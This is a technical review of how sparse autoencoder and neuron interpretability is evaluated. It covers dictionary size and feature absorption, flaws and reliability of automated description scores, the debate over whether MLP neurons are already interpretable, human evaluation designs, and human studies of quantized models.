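**Large enough dictionaries should contain both general and specific features.** On labelled sets of word beginnings, cities and biological species, average recovery at every level of generality was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For words beginning with "a", a dictionary of 512 latents had one that detected at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best general latent detected all the "ah" words but only 24–39% of each of the other three groups, because more specific latents detected those words instead.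 With 131,072, a general latent again detected at least 93% of every group, and separate latents detected the specific beginnings.

On this account, absorption and combined latents occur at intermediate dictionary sizes and disappear once a dictionary has enough latents and can use enough of them at once. This could explain the GPT-2 results, where Leask and colleagues' dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 latents but L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Peng and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. When they also used the larger $k$ for the small dictionaries, the dip in the recovery of "a" disappeared, so tight sparsity may have caused the dip more than dictionary size did.

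The conflict with Paulo and Belrose is harder to resolve. Both groups used a cosine threshold of 0.7, but Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match, and they compared dictionaries of equal size. Peng and colleagues looked for partners for 4,096 latents among as many as 131,072 candidates, which makes a match easier to find. Their overlap across datasets, 26–59%, is in the same range as the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose took as evidence against a universal set of features. The interpretations differ partly because Peng and colleagues compare the overlap with principal components, while Paulo and Belrose compare it with full agreement. Some of the trends also contradict each other. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as $k$ rose. They also found that the very rarest latents were the least likely to recur, but many latents unique to one run fired more often than latents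 that all nine runs shared.

The theory's guarantee is also much weaker than the experimental results. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, the theorem guarantees a number of atoms that grows as the cube root of dictionary size, and the cube root of 131,072 latents is about 51. Simulated dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the bound requires, so the bound is probably loose, but the theorem does not explain most of the observed persistence. Persistence is also indirect evidence for atoms, since a combined latent could persist in larger dictionaries because its parts often occur together. When the researchers broke down the latents of small dictionaries, they had to use latents from their largest dictionary in place of the unknown atoms.

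So far the tests cover only two embedding models, which assign one vector to a whole text. The doubts about stability come mostly from activations inside language models, which have one vector per token. Peng and colleagues name these activations as the natural next test of the theory.

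## Automated tests of feature descriptions

The directions in a dictionary have no names, even when the same dictionary recurs in every training run. Researchers can work out what a latent stands for by reading the passages on which it fires, but they can't do that for a hundred thousand latents, so they usually have one language model write the descriptions and a second one test them. The resulting automated interpretability score is the most common evidence that latents correspond to concepts, and researchers also use it to compare autoencoder designs.

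### Explain and predict

Researchers at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023 to describe single neurons. For a latent, it has five steps:

1. Run the model and the autoencoder over a large body of text and record where the latent fires.
2. Show a language model (the explainer) some passages on which the latent fires strongly, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Collect other passages for a test, some on which the latent fired and some on which it stayed silent.
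4. Give a second model (the scorer) the description and the test passages, and ask it to predict the latent's behaviour.
5. Compare the predictions with the record.

The last two steps vary. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four common versions:

- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
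- **Detection.** The scorer says whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. The test mixes passages with strong firing and random passages without any.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marks are in the right places.
- **Purity.** The scorer rates ordinary text by how well it fits the description. The score is high if the latent's strongest firings fall on the text that fits.

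The detection score is the area under the ROC curve. For yes-or-no answers, this equals the average of the share of firing passages that the scorer accepts and the share of silent passages that it rejects. Random guessing gives 0.5.

### How a latent can miss most dogs and still score near 100%

In a hypothetical set of a million passages, 10,000 are about dogs. A latent fires on 1,000 of these and on nothing else, and the explainer labels it "dogs". We assume the scorer always recognises a dog passage.

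All 1,000 firing passages are about dogs, so the scorer accepts every one that appears in the test. Of the 999,000 silent passages, 9,000 are about dogs, and the scorer wrongly accepts those. The detection score is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000} + \frac{990{,}000}{999{,}000}\right) \approx 0.995$$

Anyone who used the latent to find passages about dogs would miss nine out of ten, but the test would hardly ever include the missed passages. Its positive cases come only from passages on which the latent fired, and a sample of 50 passages on which it did not fire would contain, on average, fewer than 0.5 about dogs.

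Sampling the test passages at random from the whole corpus doesn't help, because the "dogs" label would then be right on 99.1% of passages and the label "never fires" on 99.9%.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a related problem with random samples. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. If it contains neither, a scorer given the label "Socrates" correctly predicts that the latent never fires, and the label gets a perfect score even though it misses the unrelated mentions of Los Angeles.

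### Feature sensitivity

The dog example lacks dog passages chosen without regard to whether the latent fires. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) generate such passages with a language model. For each latent, they collect 15 short passages on which it fires and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones that share whatever the examples have in common. For a latent that fires on "watermelon", the new texts might mention a sorbet recipe or a watermelon-eating competition. Sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which the latent fires.

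The language model is not given a description of the latent. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to trigger the latent, apparently because descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise. Leaving it out also helps the test distinguish two possible faults in the dog example. If the latent fires on a recognisable kind of dog passage, such as breed descriptions, the new texts will be breed descriptions too and the latent will pass, so the only fault is that the label is too broad. If the latent fires on an arbitrary tenth of dog passages, most of the new texts will fail to trigger it, and a better label would not help.

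Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million, trained on Gemma-2-2B, and could test 2,061 of them. Of those tested, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these high-scoring latents, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, and eight never fired on the new texts. Three of these eight failures may be artefacts, because the new texts opened with the target words and so gave the latents no preceding context.

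Ten texts give only a coarse estimate of a latent's sensitivity, but chance explains little of the low scoring. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the texts were independent, only about two would have scored 0.5 or lower. Poor imitations also explain little of it. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to trigger a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples.

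About 6% of the well-described latents failed to fire in at least half of the cases where they should have. The tested latents were probably an easy group, because the researchers excluded those that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and those that often stopped firing when their own examples were cut to about 20 tokens. The second exclusion removed latents that need a long context. In the comparison of dictionary sizes, this filtering removed 79% of the sampled latents in the widest dictionaries and 51% in the narrowest.

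Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline appeared in all seven autoencoder designs tested, including Matryoshka autoencoders, and persisted when the researchers adjusted for how often latents fire. Among dictionaries of the same size, those with a higher L0 had higher average sensitivity. Absorption would produce both patterns, since wider dictionaries and a lower L0 both encourage it. Peng and colleagues found that general latents recovered in their largest dictionaries. No such recovery appears here, even with a million latents, but L0 did not rise with dictionary size as it did in their experiments.

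Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the automated interpretability score and 0.06 with the largest cosine between the latent's direction and any other latent's. An auditor therefore can't infer sensitivity from either of these usual scores.

### Ranking firings by strength

Most automated tests also treat every latent as equally important. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* starts instead from the purpose of a dictionary, which is to let people explain a model's behaviour in terms of latents. For this, latents and concepts should correspond one to one, at a level of detail that suits the explanation. The paper calls such a set of latents an atomic interpretable unit basis and derives five requirements from it: no two latents represent the same concept, every concept has a latent, no latent represents several concepts, every latent fires on some input, and only a few latents fire on any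 one input.

The paper proposes a test called DAME for the third requirement. It sorts the inputs for each latent into low, medium and high activation, then gives the scorer one passage from each group to rank by activation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. Every question includes all three levels, so a label can't pass if it leads the scorer to predict no activation for every passage.

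A check of DAME used 80 artificial latents, each with a correct description and an altered one that swapped strong and moderate firing. DAME identified the correct description in all 80 cases. Predicting firing strength in fixed bins did so in 67, and scoring only whether the latent fires did so in at most 22, because both descriptions imply firing on the same inputs.

The paper then applied DAME to more than 600 autoencoders and divided the latents of each into four groups by their average share of the total activation. For latents in the top group, 61.8% of the orders were right, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The top group scored lower in 65% of the autoencoders, and the difference was statistically significant for five of seven designs. The difference is only 2.3 percentage points, however, and would not show in an average over all latents.

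Redundancy was more clearly concentrated in the top group. Two latents counted as redundant if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. By this measure, the median autoencoder's top group had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per latent as its active latents overall. The top latents make up much of any explanation that a dictionary gives, so a dictionary can have a respectable average score and still be least reliable for the latents people use most.

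### How much of a score comes from the pipeline

Comparisons like these assume that a score is a property of the latent. van der Ben and colleagues tested this by scoring the same latents repeatedly while changing one thing at a time: the corpus, the random draw of example passages, the explainer model, or the wording of the description. They used autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 100 to 270 latents per condition.

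Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where the first variance is between latents and the second is between repeated scores of the same latent. A value near 1 means that the scores reflect stable differences between latents. Below 0.5 counts as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no stable difference to find. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus:

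| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description had little effect on the scores, except for fuzzing. Drawing different examples from the same corpus changed the scores almost completely. For simulation on Pythia, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, while the choice of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The choice of autoencoder accounted for at most 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

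A change of corpus is the hardest case to interpret, because a latent for legal language may rightly score lower on computer code. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text, where specialisation is a much less plausible explanation.

The best-scoring latents changed from draw to draw, even though average scores changed little. On Pythia, mean detection stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, which is less than one shared latent when there are 250 in total. Researchers who pick the best-scoring latents for closer study are therefore choosing partly at random. Comparing descriptions does not reveal the problem, because they remained similar even when the scores changed.

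A low ICC can mean that the scores are noisy or that the latents barely differ. If nearly all the latents are about equally easy to describe, even a little noise will reorder them. Either way the ranking is useless, although the average may still be informative. The problem therefore matters less for the 2.3-point gap that DAME found, which is an average over thousands of latents and persisted on six autoencoders with every combination of two explainers and two scorers. It matters more for Tian and colleagues' list of well-described but insensitive latents, because an unknown number of the 1,347 might have fallen below 0.9 on another draw.

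van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating any evaluation with several draws. They would distrust a score if its ICC is below 0.5, or if the best latents overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts. They used a single scorer model and one layer of each language model, so other set-ups could be more or less stable. Their study also concerns only reliability, and a perfectly repeatable detection score would still pass the dog latent.

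### Predicting a latent and showing that it matters

Even a complete and repeatable description of when a latent fires does not show what the latent does. Suppose a latent fires exactly when a model is about to give an incorrect answer. The description "incorrect answer" would score perfectly on every test discussed so far, including sensitivity. But if suppressing the latent leaves the answers unchanged, the latent is at most useful for predicting errors. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find this out, and explain-and-predict tests do not include that step.

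Descriptions of when latents fire can also make two latents look more different than they are. In one TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found a latent that fires on "the" and another that fires mostly on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample but only seven times together, so an explainer would reasonably give them separate labels. However, their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74. On 18 prompts where neither latent was active, adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by a similar amount. The paper calls this sharding, meaning that several latents write nearly the same thing into the model, each in its own context.

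The reverse also happens, when a description omits a neuron's single effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap argue that researchers should look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire.

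### Goodfire's tests of ordinary neurons

That example comes from a wider return to studying neurons, the units that sparse autoencoders were supposed to replace. These neurons are in a transformer's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Each neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that later layers read. If neurons are themselves interpretable, an audit could skip the dictionary and avoid doubts about whether it matches the model.

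In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder latents. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, went much further that October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and could study networks directly, without a learned decomposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

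These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron might well count two unrelated jobs. Cammarata also says the percentage changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activations, and advises against treating it as precise.

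*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would raise perplexity by about 6%.

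The study then traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes", each with its own computational role. Most neurons had only one mode, or one whose effect far outweighed that of the others. The study also included random directions as a baseline, which is important because a tidy description means less if random directions yield one too.

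To test the descriptions, research agents ran experiments on each neuron and summarised its behaviour in words. Alongside a mode classification test, for neurons with more than one role, there were three main tests:

- **Detection.** A judge model with the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly. Using the predicted values in place of the switched-off neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored.
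- **Input synthesis.** Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The detection result has the same weakness as the dog example, since random text contains few near misses. Input synthesis is closer to a sensitivity test, because the new text comes from the description rather than recorded firings. But the text is written to produce the strongest firing, and a neuron that fires strongly on one carefully written passage may still not fire on many ordinary ones. Simulation is the most informative of the three, because a prediction scores well only if it restores something the model needs, so the test connects the description to the neuron's effect. It applies to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found to be the most influential and the easiest to describe.

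### Objections to the neuron results

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomed the work but argued that the result depends heavily on which prompts and documents the researchers used. Interpretability is supposed to reveal unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a description that works on ordinary text may fail where an auditor needs it most. The post suggests testing on patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, nonsense text, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The low agreement between corpora that van der Ben and colleagues found for latents gives this objection some empirical support, although nobody has yet run the proposed tests on Goodfire's neurons.

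*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the sparsity figure more quantitatively. It measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. According to the theory of atomic units, the count matters because people can't follow an explanation with thousands of terms, however clear each term is.

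Goodfire's 7.8% figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but they left intact a further expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when that expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the required share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models assign tokens to experts. Neither the same check on Goodfire's model nor a labelling study of the 90% claim has been done yet.

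Some researchers doubt that the argument changes much. The news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found Cammarata's essay interesting but not a significant update on the field as a whole. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Both commented on the October essay before the November tests appeared.

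Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress features in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, by contrast, holds that superposition mixes unrelated concepts within single neurons. Shone and Dunlap's evidence favours Linsefors on this point, because a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But many autoencoders, including those in the sensitivity study, decompose the residual stream, so if Linsefors is right, clean neurons would not make them unnecessary.

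To avoid the circularity of the dog example, researchers can choose a neuron by its description and then test it on text that someone else has labelled. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this for harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

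## Human evaluations

Researchers usually call a latent interpretable if a person can understand it, so a score from a language model is a stand-in for human judgement. Human tests of interpretability are older than sparse autoencoders. The best-known design comes from research on topic models, which sort a collection of documents into themes and describe each theme by its most probable words.

### Spotting the intruding word

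Researchers used to judge topic models mainly by how well the models predicted unseen text, and assumed that the topics were meaningful. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish et al., 2009) tested this assumption with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker looked for an intruder among six words shown in random order. Five were the most probable words of one topic, and the intruder was improbable in that topic but common in another. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", the intruder, "apple", is easy to find. A topic's score was the share of eight workers who found its intruder.

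One topic from New York Times articles included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. In a second task, workers read a document's title and opening and picked which of four topics didn't belong to it.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. With 100 or 150 topics, the correlated topic model was the best at predicting unseen words in both collections, but the workers were worst at spotting intruders in its topics. Across the models, better prediction tended to go with less recognisable topics. The test may be partly at fault, because the correlated topic model learns related topics, and an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot. Even so, the result was an early reason for caution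 about scores such as perplexity, which is calculated from the same likelihood of unseen text.

### The main designs

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) calls tests like these human-grounded, because people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Studies of sparse autoencoders mostly use four designs:

| Design | What people do | What it controls for |
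|---|---|---|
| Blind rating | Rate latents or descriptions without knowing their source or existing scores | Favouring one method or copying another judge |
| Intruder detection | Find the passage on which the latent did not fire | The quality of the description, since there isn't one |
| Prediction | Use a description to say where the latent fires | Descriptions that sound good but don't help |
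| Matching to annotations | Label concepts in the data without seeing any latents | Choosing a concept to fit the latent afterwards |

A fair blind rating should match latents on firing rate as well as hide their source, because two autoencoders may differ in how often their latents fire. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples 25 latents from each of three autoencoders so that the firing rates match. The judges were language models, but the same design would work with people. They found a concept for all 25 latents from an ordinary dictionary, 24 from a dictionary with fewer learned parameters, and 21 from the smallest dictionary. With groups this small, a gap as large as the one between 25 and 21 would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The similar scores of 25 and 24 are therefore weak evidence that those two dictionaries are equally interpretable.

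Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, asked two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders to rate descriptions of 40 latents. Each description linked what makes a latent fire to what it promotes in the output, for example linking text about cats to words like "cute". The raters saw neither the model judge's scores nor each other's ratings. Their ratings correlated with the judge's scores at 0.81 and 0.78, and they agreed with its pass-or-fail decisions on 38 and 37 of the 40 latents.

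### Intruder tests without descriptions

An explain-and-predict test scores a latent and its description together, so a poor description can lower a clear latent's score. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided this by adapting the intruder test. The judge looks for the intruder among five 32-token passages, so random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The latent fires on four of the passages, and the firing tokens are marked. The intruder is a passage on which other latents fire but this one does not, with random tokens marked. The four firing passages come from the same tenth of the latent's range of firing strengths, so the test can be run on weak firings as well as strong ones.

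The researchers acted as the human judges and averaged 65% accuracy on 56 latents from a small language model, and 78% on the strongest firings. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same test had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. It was usually a little less accurate than the humans, which suggests that it wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see. The choice of judge matters, since Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was right only 27% of the time.

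Human intruder scores correlated less strongly with the usual automated scores for the same latents (0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection) than with Claude's intruder scores. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since Claude did the same task as the humans, while fuzzing and detection involve a description.

Two people also judged 40 latents independently, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. However, each latent had only three to five questions, so the scores are very coarse. Even with ten questions, the score for a latent with a true accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of 15 percentage points. The judges had also designed the test, and they could learn a latent's pattern from repeated questions about it, although Paulo and Belrose mixed up the order to limit this.

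The dog latent from the previous section, which fires on a tenth of dog passages, would easily pass an intruder test, because the intruder would rarely be one of the dog passages it misses. The test is better at finding merged concepts. If a latent fires equally strongly on Socrates and Los Angeles, the four firing passages mix the two and the intruder is hard to pick out. But if it always fires strongly on Socrates and weakly on Los Angeles, each question contains only one of them, and the latent passes.

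A variant of the test addresses that gap. All five passages make the latent fire, but one comes from a different range of strengths. When four passages were among the strongest and one was weak, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. If most latents were simple on-or-off detectors of a single concept, its accuracy should have stayed near chance, which is 20%. Some of the accuracy above chance may come from passages that express one concept to different degrees, so a high score does not prove that a latent has merged two concepts.

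### Predicting where a latent fires

Descriptions still need testing, because people use them to decide which latents to study. For *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each judged 50 latents. For each latent, they read a description and two texts with similar meanings, then chose the text that activates the latent. With descriptions from the best method, annotators chose correctly for an average of 43.67 of the 50 latents, compared with 25 for guessing. This test is harder than one with random passages, because a broad label such as "dogs" doesn't help when both texts are about dogs.

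Jin and colleagues used human predictions to check whether GPT-5-mini could replace people as a judge. Three annotators worked on 30 latents from two autoencoder designs. For each latent, they read 15 passages on which it fired, wrote their own description, and predicted whether it would fire on 15 new passages. Each annotator made 450 predictions, and on average 97.3% of them matched the model's. The correlation between the human and model scores averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the annotators.

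These two results are compatible because many of the predictions are easy and the scores are close together. In the paper's sample question about a latent for round shapes, nine of the 15 passages don't contain the word "round" or "circular", so people and models will nearly always reject them. Most designs have average scores of about 0.92, so small disagreements are enough to change their order.

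A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the model gets all 15 predictions right for each latent in one half of the 30 latents and 14 right for each latent in the other half. An annotator disagrees with the model on one prediction for each of 12 latents, six in each half. They still agree on 97.3% of predictions, but the annotator's score is 14 instead of 15 for six latents and 15 instead of 14 for another six, so the correlation between their scores is only 0.2. If the model had scored 8 out of 15 on each latent in the second half, the same number of disagreements would have left a correlation of 0.99.

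The match rate therefore depends heavily on how easy the passages are, and the correlation depends on how much the latents differ. If each latent counts as one observation, a correlation of 0.74 from 30 latents has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.87. This reasonably supports using GPT-5-mini to separate clear latents from obscure ones, but it doesn't show that people would notice the difference between the new design's average score of 0.924 and ordinary BatchTopK's 0.921.

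### Matching latents to human annotations

Image datasets often come with labels that people made for other purposes, and researchers can reuse them to evaluate any number of dictionaries. This is useful in vision, where papers have tended to rely on reconstruction, sparsity and overlap. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that the standard scores for vision autoencoders did not correlate with one another or with an automated interpretability score they had adapted to images.

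Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, therefore compared latents with human labels directly. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes such as colour and pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each label, they recorded on which images a latent fires and calculated

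$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the latent's firings that fall on labelled images, and $R$ is the share of labelled images on which it fires.

A concept may be spread over several latents, so the method can also build a small group of them. It picks the latent that best matches the label, removes the images this latent covers, and looks for another that matches the remaining images. The group counts as active if any member fires. The search stops when a new member no longer raises the $F_1$ score or the group reaches its size limit, which was three in the main experiments.

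Testing groups of latents is a fair way to find out whether the information is present, but it can hide absorption. In the earlier animal example, the absorbing "animal" latent misses the quarter of animals that are dogs, so its $F_1$ score is 0.86. Adding the "dog" latent raises the score to 1, the same as for the faithful dictionary. An auditor who wants to detect absorption therefore also needs the single-latent score.

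A latent can also match a label because of a coincidence in the data. If most birds with white bellies in the photographs are gulls, a gull latent will match the label "white belly". To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one labelled respect. A gull latent's activation should stay the same when only the belly changes. They edited the originals with an image generator, then checked the results with a classifier and by hand. In synCUB, one attribute of a bird changes, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, while the pose and background stay the same. In synCOCO, one kind of object disappears from a scene.

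For each pair, a matched group scores 1 if it switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it stays the same. The final score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\mathrm{add}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ is the average for attributes that the edit added and $\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$ the average for those it removed. If the right group switches on in 40% of pairs and the right group switches off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.7. On synCOCO, where objects are only removed, $\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ is set to zero.

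The researchers tested four autoencoder designs with 128 to 4,096 latents. Because a larger dictionary produces more matches by chance, they subtracted the matching score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. On the bird data, TopK dictionaries matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 latents, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved with size for every design and then levelled off, while the response to edits eventually declined for three of the four. The fourth, Matryoshka, kept improving up to 2,048 latents but scored lower overall. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

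That advice may not carry over to language models. These dictionaries are small by comparison, and in most of them the number of active latents stayed at 32 as the dictionary grew. Peng and colleagues found that general features can drop out of larger text dictionaries under tight sparsity and return when more latents are allowed to be active. This could explain part of the decline here. The method also gives no credit to a latent that represents a clear concept nobody labelled.

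### What people notice in quantized models

People can judge a quantized model's answers without looking at any latents. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) asked native-level speakers of five languages to compare answers from a 103-billion-parameter model with those from its quantized versions. The raters saw the two answers in random order and said which they preferred, for 150 harder prompts and 150 easier ones in each language.

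The human score is the quantized model's win rate minus 50%, divided by 50%. Zero means no preference, and −16% means that the quantized model won 42% of comparisons. With four-bit weights, the results were:

| Language | People, harder prompts | GPT-4 as judge, harder prompts | People, easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | −16.6% | −10.5% | −9.4% |
| Spanish | −4.6% | −16.6% | −1.4% |
| Japanese | −16.0% | −15.3% | +2.6% |
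| Korean | −4.6% | −5.8% | −8.0% |
| English | −7.4% | not reported | −10.0% |

On automatic benchmarks, the same model lost only 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics severely underestimate the damage. Their claim that the metrics underestimate it is well supported, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because win rate and benchmark accuracy are on different scales. People may consistently prefer an answer that is only slightly better. The prompts in the human evaluation were also harder than the benchmarks, so some of the gap comes from that difference in difficulty.

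With 150 prompts, the 95% margin of sampling error for any one language is up to about 16 percentage points on this scale, so even the French and Japanese results are borderline. The average over the four non-English languages on harder prompts, −10.5%, is more reliable. Some results went the other way, with Japanese raters preferring the eight-bit model to the original on both sets of prompts, by 7.4% and 12.0%.

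The study is often remembered for finding, on automatic benchmarks, that languages in non-Latin scripts suffer most. On the harder prompts, however, human raters marked down the four-bit model about equally, by 10.6% in French and Spanish and by 10.3% in Japanese and Korean. GPT-4's ratings came close to the human average, at −12.1%, but differed from the human ratings for Spanish.

Later studies have conflicting results on whether quantization harms performance more in other languages than in English. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B with a different quantization method and found no disproportionate loss. It used only automatic tests and acknowledges that native speakers might still notice differences in how natural the text sounds.

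Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used a language model to rate answers from a 7-billion-parameter model on a seven-point scale. At four bits, any loss in English prose or Chinese was too small to detect at the study's resolution of 0.3 points. At three bits, the loss was 0.5 points in English prose and 0.9 in Chinese. Kaplan reconciles the earlier studies by pointing out that large models tolerate four bits better than small ones and that automatic metrics are insensitive.

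Model size can't fully explain the disagreement, because Marchisio and colleagues found visible harm in a model larger than the 70-billion-parameter one. The studies also used different quantization and judging methods. Raters who see two answers side by side may notice differences that disappear when a judge scores each answer alone. Kaplan reviewed 32 of the judge model's ratings by hand and disputed none. However, neither later study had native speakers compare the answers, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

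### Cost, expertise and plausible labels

Human evaluation costs much more for a dictionary than for a topic model. Chang and colleagues paid 7 to 15 cents per ten-question job. At those rates, asking eight people ten questions about each of 65,536 latents would cost roughly $37,000 to $79,000, and probably more because passages take longer to read than single words.

Human evaluations use small samples, which are better for estimating an average than for finding rare failures. Tian and colleagues found that about 6% of well-described latents did not activate on at least half of the new texts that should have triggered them. If that rate held elsewhere, a random sample of 30 well-described latents would have about a 16% chance of including none with this failure.

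The expertise annotators need depends on the latent. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their topics because early trials required too much encyclopedic knowledge. Jin and colleagues' annotators had high-school-level English, which is enough for a latent about round shapes but perhaps not for one about citations of Supreme Court cases. Specialists are harder to recruit. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) paid five doctoral students $50 each to try a tool for examining latents. All five already knew about sparse autoencoders, so their experience is weak evidence of how other users would manage.

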